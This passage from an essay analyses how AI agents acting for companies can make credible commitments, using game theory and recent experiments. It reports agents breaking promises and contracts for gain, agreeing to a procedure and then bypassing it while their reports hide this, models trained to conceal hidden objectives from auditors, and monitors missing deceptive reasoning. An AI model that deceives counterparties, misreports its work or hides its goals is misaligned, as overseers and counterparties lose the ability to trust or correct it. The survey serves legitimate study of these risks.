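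An accuracy of 88% could be enough to make honesty the better choice for the carrier. Suppose the retailer's agent cooperates whenever it judges that the carrier's program will keep the clauses, and that it judges both honest and dishonest programs correctly with probability a. An honest carrier then expects 3a, and a dishonest one expects a + 5(1 − a) = 5 − 4a. The honest carrier expects more if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, the honest carrier expects 2.64 and the dishonest one 1.48.

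But this assumes that the carrier can't influence the errors. The SPARC strategies weren't written to deceive a language model, whereas a dishonest carrier would try many versions of its program and submit one that fools the reader. The benchmark question is also easier than the retailer's, because a program can cooperate for ten rounds and sell the addresses in the eleventh.

All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones are much stronger. In the Lean project by Duclaux and colleagues, for example, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Those agents had a proof checker to catch their mistakes. A retailer's agent could use one too if the carrier's program were simple enough.

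### Language models as writers of code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to maximise it by any means, and some to use deception where it would help. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which then played ten rounds. The programs could also read each other during play.

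They used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points if the other player takes a coin of that colour, so taking every coin, whatever its colour, is a form of defection.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code to mislead a reader. The agents told only to maximise their score mixed attack and defence. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated its opponent's next move before choosing its own.

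The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. All three types scored best against cooperative agents, but the cooperative agents' losses were moderate. In a simulation of which types would spread, the purely score-maximising type took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

It is hard to tell how much of this cooperation came from disclosure. The programs examined each other's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled into variants of tit for tat, which works in repeated games without access to the other player's code. The experiment shows that models can write programs that respond to other programs, but it is weak evidence that disclosure would secure a one-off deal like the database request.

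In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the other agent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it over several rounds using the game's score and tests that catch programming errors. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. In such games the agents have largely the same goals, so these results don't show that the method would stop a carrier with a reason to cheat.

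### Why disclosing a language model reveals less

The programs in these studies are short, and their rules are visible in the text. The carrier's agent is more likely to be a language model with billions of weights, a prompt and a set of tools. Lin and colleagues call a neural network's weights a "representational bottleneck" because one agent can't readily interpret another's. The weights aren't organised by rule or purpose, and many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

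Two companies can easily check that they run the same model with the same prompt by comparing hashes, but a match doesn't guarantee that the two copies will cooperate. The exact-match program is safe because it is written to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against everything else. Two copies of a language model have no such rule and might both defect. They may also act differently from each other because their outputs can be random or because they receive different messages.

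Proofs are even harder to produce. A proof that the carrier's agent will never send an address to a marketing firm would have to cover every order note, email and web page the agent might read. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving things about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

A prompt is easy to read, but it isn't a program in the same sense, because an instruction such as "never pass on a customer's address" has no fixed effect. The agent's behavior depends on how the model responds to that instruction together with everything else it reads, and a later message may persuade the agent to make an exception. If the retailer's agent is a language model too, the carrier could also add a comment to its code to persuade that agent to trust the carrier.

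Simulation is the most promising of the three, because the retailer doesn't have to understand the model to run it. But it takes a lot of computation. If one planning run takes 200 calls to the model, a chain of 20 simulations takes 4,000. A small number of runs can also miss rare behaviour. If the agent sells the addresses once in 1,000 runs, the retailer has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 runs. If the carrier doesn't want to share its weights, the retailer has to send its tests to the carrier's server, where another model could answer them.

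That last problem affects ordinary programs too, since the code the carrier shows may not be the code it runs. Attestation can link the two, but it doesn't stop a second program from selling the addresses. The game-theoretic results don't cover this case because they assume that each program controls everything its player does.

The carrier can avoid some of these difficulties by disclosing only the gateway that checks its agent's actions, which can be a small ordinary program. The retailer's agent could read the gateway's code, or try to prove that it blocks every message containing an address unless the message is going to a driver. The carrier could keep the model behind the gateway secret. This works for rules that a gateway can check, such as the spending limit in clause 2, but not for clause 6, which depends on the model's goal.

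## Committing to a goal

Clause 6 is a promise that the carrier's agent will choose routes in the retailer's interest. Unlike the other five clauses, it commits the agent to a goal, which also applies in situations that have not yet arisen. Such a promise is hard to verify, but the retailer might still want it, because a list of permitted actions covers only the situations that someone anticipated.

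### What a list of actions leaves out

Suppose the declaration lets the agent send vans by the northern or the southern road, and a burst water main closes the northern one. The agent could send every van south, pay for a toll tunnel that the declaration doesn't list, or hold the less urgent parcels until tomorrow. A strict gateway would refuse the tunnel even if it were best for the retailer. A looser one would permit all three options, and the agent could pick whichever earned the carrier most. An agent that shared the retailer's goal would look for the retailer's best option, even though nobody had foreseen the closure.

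Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side should do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people almost never write one. They can't imagine everything that might happen, working out and drafting the extra terms costs money, and courts can't verify some of the relevant facts. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps, since the parties probably don't expect delivery after a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same problem when they specify what a system should aim for. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign a value to each.

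Parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more. This is risky for the retailer, because at 14:00 the vans are loaded and there is no time to find another carrier. The carrier could then demand an extra 200 euros to use the tunnel, which economists call a hold-up. The original contract affects how severe the hold-up can be, because it determines what happens if the new talks fail. A default such as "use the southern road at the agreed price" would limit what the carrier could demand.

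Contracts between people also have implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes with a human mover on the same terms. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the human walks around it because courts, employers and customs penalise people who break vases. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't adequately replace these implied terms, since nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients.

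A carrier's agent built on a language model probably knows many of these customs, and wouldn't need a clause against driving through a police cordon. But implied terms mostly cover what any reasonable carrier would do. They help less when the southern road and the tunnel are both reasonable routes and the two companies prefer different ones.

### A visible goal can work as a commitment

If the retailer could see the agent's goal, that alone might make the agent's promises credible. Economists have studied this idea in firms that hire managers. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that an owner can gain by giving a manager a goal other than profit, provided competitors know what that goal is.

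Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A profit-maximising firm produces (12 − q)/2 when its rival produces q, so each firm produces 4 and earns 16. Suppose the first firm then visibly appoints an agent that values profit plus 3 for every unit sold. This agent acts as if the price were 3 higher and produces (15 − q)/2. The rival expects the first firm to produce more, so it produces less.

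| First firm's agent values | Rival sees the appointment | First firm's output | Rival's output | Price | First firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Profit plus 3 per unit | Yes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Profit plus 3 per unit | No | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 |

The agent doesn't maximise profit, yet the firm earns more because of how the rival responds. If the rival can't see the appointment and keeps producing 4, the firm earns less than it would with an agent that maximised profit. If both firms visibly appoint such agents, each choosing its best bonus given the other's, the bonus is 2.40 per unit and each firm earns only 11.52.

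A visible goal can support a promise in the same way. In the version of the database request where the retailer's agent moves first, suppose the carrier's agent values each unit of the retailer's payoff at *a* units of the carrier's. Keeping the clauses is then worth 3 + 3*a* to the carrier's agent and selling the addresses is worth 5, so it keeps the clauses if *a* is at least two thirds. A retailer that can see this will grant access, and the carrier earns 3 instead of 1.

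The carrier has a reason to cheat because an agent with *a* = 0 would earn it 5 once the database is open. The firm in the table does too. If it could secretly replace its agent after the rival had settled on 3 units, it would produce 4.5 and earn 20.25.

In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), Michael Katz found that if rivals can't observe the contract between a firm and its agent, hiring the agent generally achieves nothing the firm couldn't achieve by playing the game itself. He also found exceptions in which rivals know that the firm can't fully align the agent's interests with its own, so they can predict some of the agent's behaviour without seeing the contract.

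*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. People in a large population can have preferences that differ from their real payoffs, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs spread. When people can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable, which rules out mutual defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When they can't, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the real payoffs, which rules out mutual cooperation. For outcomes without randomisation, most of these results still hold when people almost always or almost never see each other's preferences.

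The benefit of committing to a goal depends almost entirely on whether the counterparty can observe the goal. Stating it in a signed declaration doesn't make it observable.

### Changing what the delegates want

Observable goals have another use, in disputes where each side expects to win. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain. If both delegates bring armies, the payoffs are:

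| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country brings an army, the payoffs are the same except that two competing demands give each country 1 instead of leading to war. But if only one country brings an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both bring armies.

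The parliaments could agree on a particular outcome beforehand, but a country that expects to get 2 won't accept 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments change the delegates' instructions instead. Each delegate must leave their army at home and treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The delegates' choices and apparent payoffs are the same as before, so they should behave as they would have with armies. But if their demands clash, each country actually gets 1.

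Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves no country worse off however the delegates would have played, and may leave both better off. Nobody has to predict who would have backed down. The argument assumes that delegates ignore actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if the names of the actions matter, as Schelling's work on coordination suggests they sometimes do. It may also be less likely to hold for language models, which can be sensitive to wording, than for idealised players.

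The larger difficulty is that each country has to believe the other's delegate really wants to avoid a harmless clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this seems to require seeing in detail how the delegate makes decisions. They look for safe Pareto improvements that use only promises whose breach would be visible in how the game is played.

### Giving up an action instead

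One such promise is to give up an action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a contract lawyer who promises not to use loopholes. The following game is a smaller example. The retailer's and carrier's agents are negotiating a delivery fee, and each can insist on its own figure or yield. The retailer's payoff is listed first.

| | Carrier's agent yields | Carrier's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
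| Retailer's agent yields | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| Retailer's agent insists | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

At the same time, the retailer's agent chooses between a basic and a full service, and the carrier's agent decides whether to add surcharges to the invoice. These choices add the following amounts to the payoffs above:

| | No surcharges | Surcharges |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Basic service | +0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

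The carrier earns more by adding surcharges, whichever service the retailer books. The retailer's agent expects the surcharges, so it books the basic service, which adds nothing for either side. Only the dispute over the fee remains, and nobody knows who will yield.

Suppose the carrier promises not to add surcharges and backs the promise with a deposit that makes it credible. The retailer's agent books the full service, because that now gives it 1 instead of 0.5. The dispute over the fee has the same structure as before, but each side gets 1 more in every outcome, so even if both insist, each gets 1 instead of 0. The retailer can check the promise by reading the invoice, without knowing anything about the goal of the carrier's agent.

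A fixed deal might not achieve this. If each company believes its agent would have won the dispute and got 5, they will both accept a deal only if it totals at least 10, but no outcome in this game totals more than 9.

### What observable promises can't do

In the desert dispute, an agreement only to give up armies isn't safe if the delegates keep their countries' real preferences. Without armies, demanding is better than refraining whatever the other side does, because it gives 1 instead of 0 if the other side demands and 2 instead of 1 if it refrains. Both delegates therefore make demands and each country gets 1, which is worse for a country that would have got 2 with armies.

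Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider token games, in which each player secretly writes down a move in an imaginary game, both reveal their moves, and a prior agreement translates the result into real actions. In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage, and a clash between their navies gives each −10. The token game turns every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so a winner still gets 5 but a clash gives each side −4. Players should choose the same moves as before, since multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which choices are best for that player.

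This doesn't work for the desert. The outcomes worth (2, 0) and (0, 2) already have the largest total available, so any change that made one country better off would make the other worse off. A safe token game must therefore keep the payoffs of both outcomes the same. A straight-line formula that leaves two numbers unchanged, here each country's 0 and 2, leaves every number unchanged, so the clash has to stay at −3.

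The loss is therefore real in this case, but the countries could recover some of it. If both could prove what they would have done by default, they could agree to change the outcome only when those defaults would clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) achieve something similar with programs that read each other and renegotiate when their first choices would clash.

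A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), describes a scheme in which the players sell an outsider a claim to payments from them. In the desert example, the countries would play a token game instead of sending armies. If both tokens were demands, each country would receive its peaceful payoff of 1 and pay the outsider 4, leaving it with −3, as in the original war. The countries would sell the right to these payments in advance. If the outsider thinks there is a 1 in 16 chance that both will demand, the right to receive a total of 8 is worth 0.5, so each country gains 0.25 whatever happens. The scheme works only if payoffs can be transferred like money, the buyer can't influence the players, and the players don't learn the sale price before they choose.

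Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments between the players produced safe improvements substantially more often than changing the delegates' goals did. The parties may therefore lose less by relying on observable promises than the desert example suggests, at least where they can pay each other. But payments also give them more to argue about when they choose among the possible improvements.

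### Paying for results

Safe Pareto improvements help with disputes over terms, but not with the carrier's agent's choice of road. The retailer could influence that choice by making the carrier's income depend on the result. On the revealing jobs described earlier, the southern road earns the carrier an extra 30 euros and costs the retailer an extra 40. A bonus would therefore have to give the carrier more than 75% of the 40 euros saved to make the northern road worthwhile.

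In a simpler version, the carrier charges a flat fee and pays the routing costs itself. It then saves 40 euros by going north and gives up 30, so it goes north without promising anything about its agent's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the general form of this solution as selling the project to the agent, who then keeps whatever the project earns. The flat fee also covers the road closure, because the carrier has a reason to find the cheapest way round, though it will probably charge more for bearing that risk.

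A flat fee has a weakness, which is that it rewards the carrier only for what affects its own profit. If the cheapest response to the closure is to hold half the parcels until the next day, the carrier saves money and the retailer gets the complaints. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that strong rewards for measurable tasks draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. The retailer could add penalties for late parcels, but it would still reward speed and low cost at the expense of anything it couldn't measure, such as how carefully drivers handle the parcels. Sometimes a weaker incentive to save money gives a better overall result.

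### Asking a judge

The two companies could instead name a judge when they sign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this option among the reasons people leave contracts incomplete. A third party who learns about the closure later can fill the gap better than a drafter who must guess. The judge could be the fixed model and prompt that Ciliberto and colleagues suggested for requirements that are hard to formalise. Clause 6 would then become a promise to describe the situation to the judge and follow its ruling, and a record can show whether the agent did so.

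If the retailer's agent is available at 14:00, the carrier's agent can ask it. But the retailer's agent may insist on the tunnel regardless of the burden on the carrier, so a neutral judge is still useful when the two disagree.

A fixed model is quick and cheap, and both sides can test it before they sign. But after signing, the carrier could try thousands of descriptions of the closure on its own copy of the model and submit one that produces the ruling it wants. The companies could reduce this risk by letting the retailer's agent submit its own account and by taking the facts from an independent traffic service. They could also let a human arbitrator review expensive decisions later, which would give the carrier's agent a reason to predict what a fair-minded person would decide.

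### Reporting conflicts of interest

An agent's goal matters most when the two companies want different things, so the retailer could replace clause 6 with a duty to report such cases. The carrier's agent would have to flag every job on which the cheaper road for the retailer is less profitable for the carrier, and the retailer could then choose the road itself. This duty is easier to check than a goal because the carrier's accounts show its profit on each road.

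Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, model an agent that submits structured claims about its proposal, including its declared intent, to another agent that audits some of them at random. Suppose a false claim earns the agent V if it succeeds and costs it L if an audit exposes it, and the chance of exposure is p. Leaving aside the cost of writing the report, lying doesn't pay if

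p(V + L) ≥ V

If hiding a conflict earns the carrier 30 euros and audits expose 10% of hidden conflicts, the penalty has to be at least 270 euros.

Bańka and Chudziak also tested the scheme with two agents built on GPT-4.1, a trader proposing deals and a risk manager approving them. The proposals of most interest were within the permitted limits but close to them. When the trader sent only the proposal, the risk manager's cautious rules led it to reject these, and approvals fell sharply. When the trader added structured claims, the risk manager approved many more of these proposals, while bad approvals stayed consistently low. Much of this result follows from the rules, which required the risk manager to reject ambiguous proposals that came without claims. The simulation also generated the trader's true intent in advance, which the retailer can't do with the carrier.

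Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask for instructions could also be evidence of good intentions, because an agent whose goal differs from its principal's loses more when someone overrules it. They warn that counting its questions would be a poor test, since an agent could ask about harmless decisions and keep quiet about the important ones.

### Searching the model for a hidden goal

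None of these substitutes addresses what the agent is trying to do. An auditor could investigate that directly by examining the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to give answers that it believed would score highly with reward models (programs that grade a model's answers during training), even when users wouldn't want those answers. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

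Three of the four teams found the model's hidden goal, and all three had its weights and training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Four teams is a small sample, but the result suggests that a retailer that can only talk to the carrier's agent would struggle to find a hidden goal.

Later in 2025, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic researchers gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent could talk to the model and use tools that show which internal features are active. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

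*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. An auditing agent did best with tools that generate many varied prompts for the model. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own didn't make the agent more successful. How hard a behaviour was to find also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, and stronger training against disclosing it made it harder to find.

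At these success rates, a clean audit is only weak evidence that an agent has no hidden goals. If the retailer is already 90% sure that the carrier's agent has none, a clean result from an audit that finds hidden goals 42% of the time raises its confidence to only about 94%. Auditing agents built on newer models should do better, though newer models may also be better at hiding their goals. Researchers planted all of these objectives deliberately, so the results may not apply to goals that arise by accident or that a competitor plants with more care.

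Another practical obstacle is that many carriers would rent a model from an AI company and have no weights or training data to show anyone. The AI company could commission an audit and publish the result, but the audit would cover only the model. The carrier could still prompt its agent to favour the carrier's own depots, so the auditor also has to examine the agent's prompt and tools.

### Merged goals and agents that follow treaties

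Some researchers expect more advanced agents to solve this problem by changing themselves. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses Wei Dai's proposal that agents could form reliable alliances by merging their utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it.

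The carrier's and retailer's agents could, for instance, both adopt the goal of maximising the carrier's payoff plus *a* times the retailer's. On a revealing job, the northern road is better under this goal if 40*a* is more than 30, which means *a* must be above 0.75. The merged goal would also cover the road closure and everything else the declaration omits. The companies would still have to bargain over *a*, but only once.

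Leskelä doubts that agents built with current methods could do this. The proposal assumes that an agent's goal is a compact formula that others can read, but the most capable systems come from large-scale training and may be as opaque as human brains. They could be harder for each other to understand than people are, because people share an evolutionary history and these systems may have little in common. Advanced agents might eventually rebuild themselves in a more transparent form, since an agent that others can trust gets better deals. Even then, an agent could change something in its surroundings before rebuilding itself, and inspecting the rebuilt agent wouldn't reveal the change. The carrier's agent might, for example, set up a second program to sell the addresses and then adopt a harmless goal.

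Agents that can't tell whether each other's commitments are sincere could jointly build a much more capable system to judge them. Leskelä notes that nobody knows how much more capable it would need to be. Even with a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, biologists still can't explain most of what it does. The system would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and running it could cost more than the deals are worth. A cheaper possibility is a network in which agents vouch for others that they understand unusually well, perhaps because they share components.

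*Treaty-Following AI* makes the more modest proposal that agents working for governments follow their instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Such an agent would keep its government's goals but accept a limit on how it pursues them. The agent would interpret the treaty's text, so the limit could apply to cases that the drafters didn't foresee. For disputes about the text's meaning, the paper considers both the general rules for interpreting treaties and special tribunals.

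A carrier's agent could treat the six clauses the same way. It would refuse an instruction to sell the addresses, and it would have to work out for itself what clause 6 requires when the road closes. *Treaty-Following AI* presents the idea as a verifiable commitment, provided developers and lawyers can solve the remaining problems. As with any other goal, the main problem for the retailer is getting evidence that the agent gives the clauses priority, that the carrier isn't running another agent without this restriction, and that nobody retrains the first agent after the audit. Attestation can help with the last of these, but every legitimate update would then need a new audit.

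## How language-model agents handle promises in experiments

A retailer that can't inspect the carrier's agent can still look at how similar agents behave. In 2026, several groups of researchers published experiments in which language models made promises, broke them and signed contracts. A promise can fail because the agent has no means of keeping it, or because the agent gains more by breaking it. An enforced contract should help mainly with promises broken for gain, since it can't give an agent a tool it lacks.

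### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

Tang and colleagues study three kinds of empty promise. A carrier's agent might promise to send an update at 15:00 even though it runs only when somebody messages it. It might promise to email the delivery plan without having an email tool, or promise that a driver will call when it has no way to pass work to people.

In one experiment, models received requests, such as reminders and callbacks, with five different sets of tools. One set was empty, one had only basic tools such as a calculator, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system for human staff to the basic tools. The four small open models failed 45.9% of the time with no tools, 32.8% with the basic tools and 14.8% with the scheduler added. Even with a scheduler, the models sometimes promised a reminder and never set one.

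The exact rates are uncertain. The automatic checker flagged some answers that human annotators considered honest, and correcting for this could lower the 45.9% rate to about 31.5%. The frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged all the answers, including its own, so its much lower rate may also be unreliable.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the small models. The first puts the facts about the running environment in the prompt. The second adds instructions to use the right tool or report that the task is impossible. The third checks each finished answer and has the model rewrite it if it contains a false promise. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

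| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting the agent's answers works best but requires an extra check of each one. It also doesn't change the agent's tool calls, so it can replace a false promise with an honest refusal but can't make the agent set the reminder. A retailer would be better informed but would still have no delivery plan at 18:00.

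The models made these promises to users who wanted help, and the models had nothing to gain by breaking them. The results therefore measure how well a model understands its own situation, and are weak evidence of how it would treat a counterparty it could profit from cheating.

### Agreeing to a procedure and then ignoring it

An agent can also accept an instruction it is able to follow and then do something else. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) had six models check 50 files and recorded whether they opened the files one at a time, as they were supposed to, or read them all in a batch. In the default condition, worded "check these files", no model complied in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it all ten times.

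The wording of the request explains much of this. When the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. A single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default wording. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from zero to about 75%. Many of the failures therefore look more like convenient shortcuts than a settled refusal to follow the procedure.

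Compliance also varied with the task. The models recorded reasons for their decisions 97% of the time when asked to, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, even though that task offered no batch tool. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards good text without checking how the model produced it. This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because they didn't vary the main models' original training.

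For a retailer, the most useful finding may be that an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence of what it did. Nine people read the models' written answers without seeing the logs. In 15 sessions the model had followed the procedure, but most of the readers didn't recognise this in any of them. An agent that reads only the shipping tables can write the same report as one that also reads the payroll table, so the retailer has to use its server log to check whether the agent complied with clause 1.

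### Breaking a promise when it pays

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied promises that conflict with an agent's interests. They gave nine models six one-off games with three to five players. They told each model what action it had publicly announced, what the others had announced, and that it should maximise its own payoff. The model then chose its real action privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

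In one of the games, each player starts with five tokens and can put any number into a common pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, a player gets back only half a token for each one it contributes, so contributing nothing is the most profitable choice. GPT-5 broke its announcement about how much it would contribute 83% of the time. An agent that always contributed nothing would break its announcements at about the same rate, five times in six, if it announced each amount from zero to five equally often.

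The average of 56.6% overstates how often the models cheated anyone, because Shi and colleagues tested every combination of announcements, including ones where changing course hurt nobody. For example, if two players have both announced that they will volunteer for a task that needs one person, either can drop out without harming the group. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of those to gain at its expense.

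The models also didn't write the announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues expect that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But a model might avoid making promises it didn't intend to keep, which the experiment doesn't test.

Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind more than 20,000 of these departures. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for signs of deception could therefore miss many breaches. Comparing what the agent announced with what it did would be more reliable.

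*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that more closely matches the carrier's position. Two agents negotiate a catering contract, then carry it out over several weeks of payments and deliveries, while prices change and some food spoils. Nothing enforces the contract. The agents breached it in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when the other side was cooperating. Making the contract easier to fulfil didn't reduce the breaches, so incompetence is unlikely to be the main cause.

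Agents breached less often, at rates between 2.8% and 13.1%, when they were instructed not to or were told about institutions that penalise breach. They also earned significantly less. This is encouraging for a carrier that wants an honest agent, but less so for a retailer, because the carrier writes the agent's instructions and earns more if they don't forbid breach.

### The same model can be faithful or faithless

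*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a game for two agents on a board of 16 squares. A player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they need each other's help on many routes. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

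In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves but don't have to keep these promises. Each model played against a copy of itself, with a prompt that described each player as a selfish agent that cares only about its own score. The table shows how often each model broke its promises, and the two players' combined score as a share of the maximum, with and without an enforced contract written as code.

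| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Combined score, no contract | Combined score, coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The overall rate of broken promises was 32%. The plain average of the six rates is higher, at 37%, probably because some models made promises in more games than others.

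Qwen3-30B was the least reliable of the six. In the games run by Shi and colleagues, however, a version of the same model was the most reliable of the nine, breaking its announcements 29.4% of the time. Promise-keeping therefore doesn't seem to be a stable trait that a retailer could look up by model name. A carrier's agent with a good record in one kind of deal may be unreliable in another.

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the boards where each player needed the other. When Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen3-30B averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a coded contract, they averaged 65.2 and 48.5. Qwen3-30B thus scored higher when it couldn't break its promises, as Schelling's account of promises would suggest.

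### Earlier contracts between learning agents

Researchers had studied contracts between artificial agents before language models could negotiate them. In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then choose their moves secretly. Agents that agreed on contracts restricting their moves outperformed agents that couldn't negotiate.

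Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that broke their agreements, and these gained an advantage over the honest agents. The advantage shrank greatly when the honest agents punished those that had broken an agreement. Punishment works here because the players keep meeting over many turns, whereas a carrier's agent created for a single job would not.

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Andreas Haupt and colleagues instead studied agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. One agent proposes a contract that moves rewards between the agents based on their actions, and the environment applies it automatically if the others accept. If the available contracts are varied enough and every agent can see the full state of the game, the agents achieve the highest total reward in every equilibrium where they would also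 act rationally after any deviation.

A high total can still leave one agent with most of the gain. Wyse and colleagues add that agents in this line of work bargained only over a number in a fixed contract. A 2023 project by Julian Yocum and colleagues extended the approach to the video game Minecraft, but its contracts only adjusted rewards. Language models can negotiate the terms of a contract, and CT-Bench tests how well they do this.

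### Contracts as code and contracts in words

In CT-Bench, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate which squares each will pay for. With a coded contract, a judge model turns the agreement into a structured file that both players must accept. The game's software then makes each payment automatically, and a player that has run out of the chips it promised scores zero.

Coded contracts raised the average combined score from 0.77 to 0.89. Most of the gain came from three models that had done badly without a contract, as the table shows. In another version of the game, where players swap chips immediately, coded contracts raised the score only from 0.81 to 0.84. This fits the theory, because a player that receives its chips right away has less need to rely on a promise.

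Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts in ordinary language. The judge reads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the next move. If so, the software makes the payment as before. On the boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language.

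Surprisingly, an enforced contract did worse than no contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game. Each player needed two chips from the other on these boards, so the contracts usually left something to arrange later. Players made only 0.7 of these later arrangements per game after signing a contract in ordinary language, compared with 1.4 after signing a coded one.

Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the contract. When a model declined a further trade, it cited the existing contract in its reasoning 94% of the time if the contract was in ordinary language and 74% of the time if it was coded. The difference may be because a list of squares makes gaps in the contract easier to see, while a long conversation can leave an agent with the impression that everything is settled. This explanation is tentative because the reasons a model writes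 down may not be what caused its choice.

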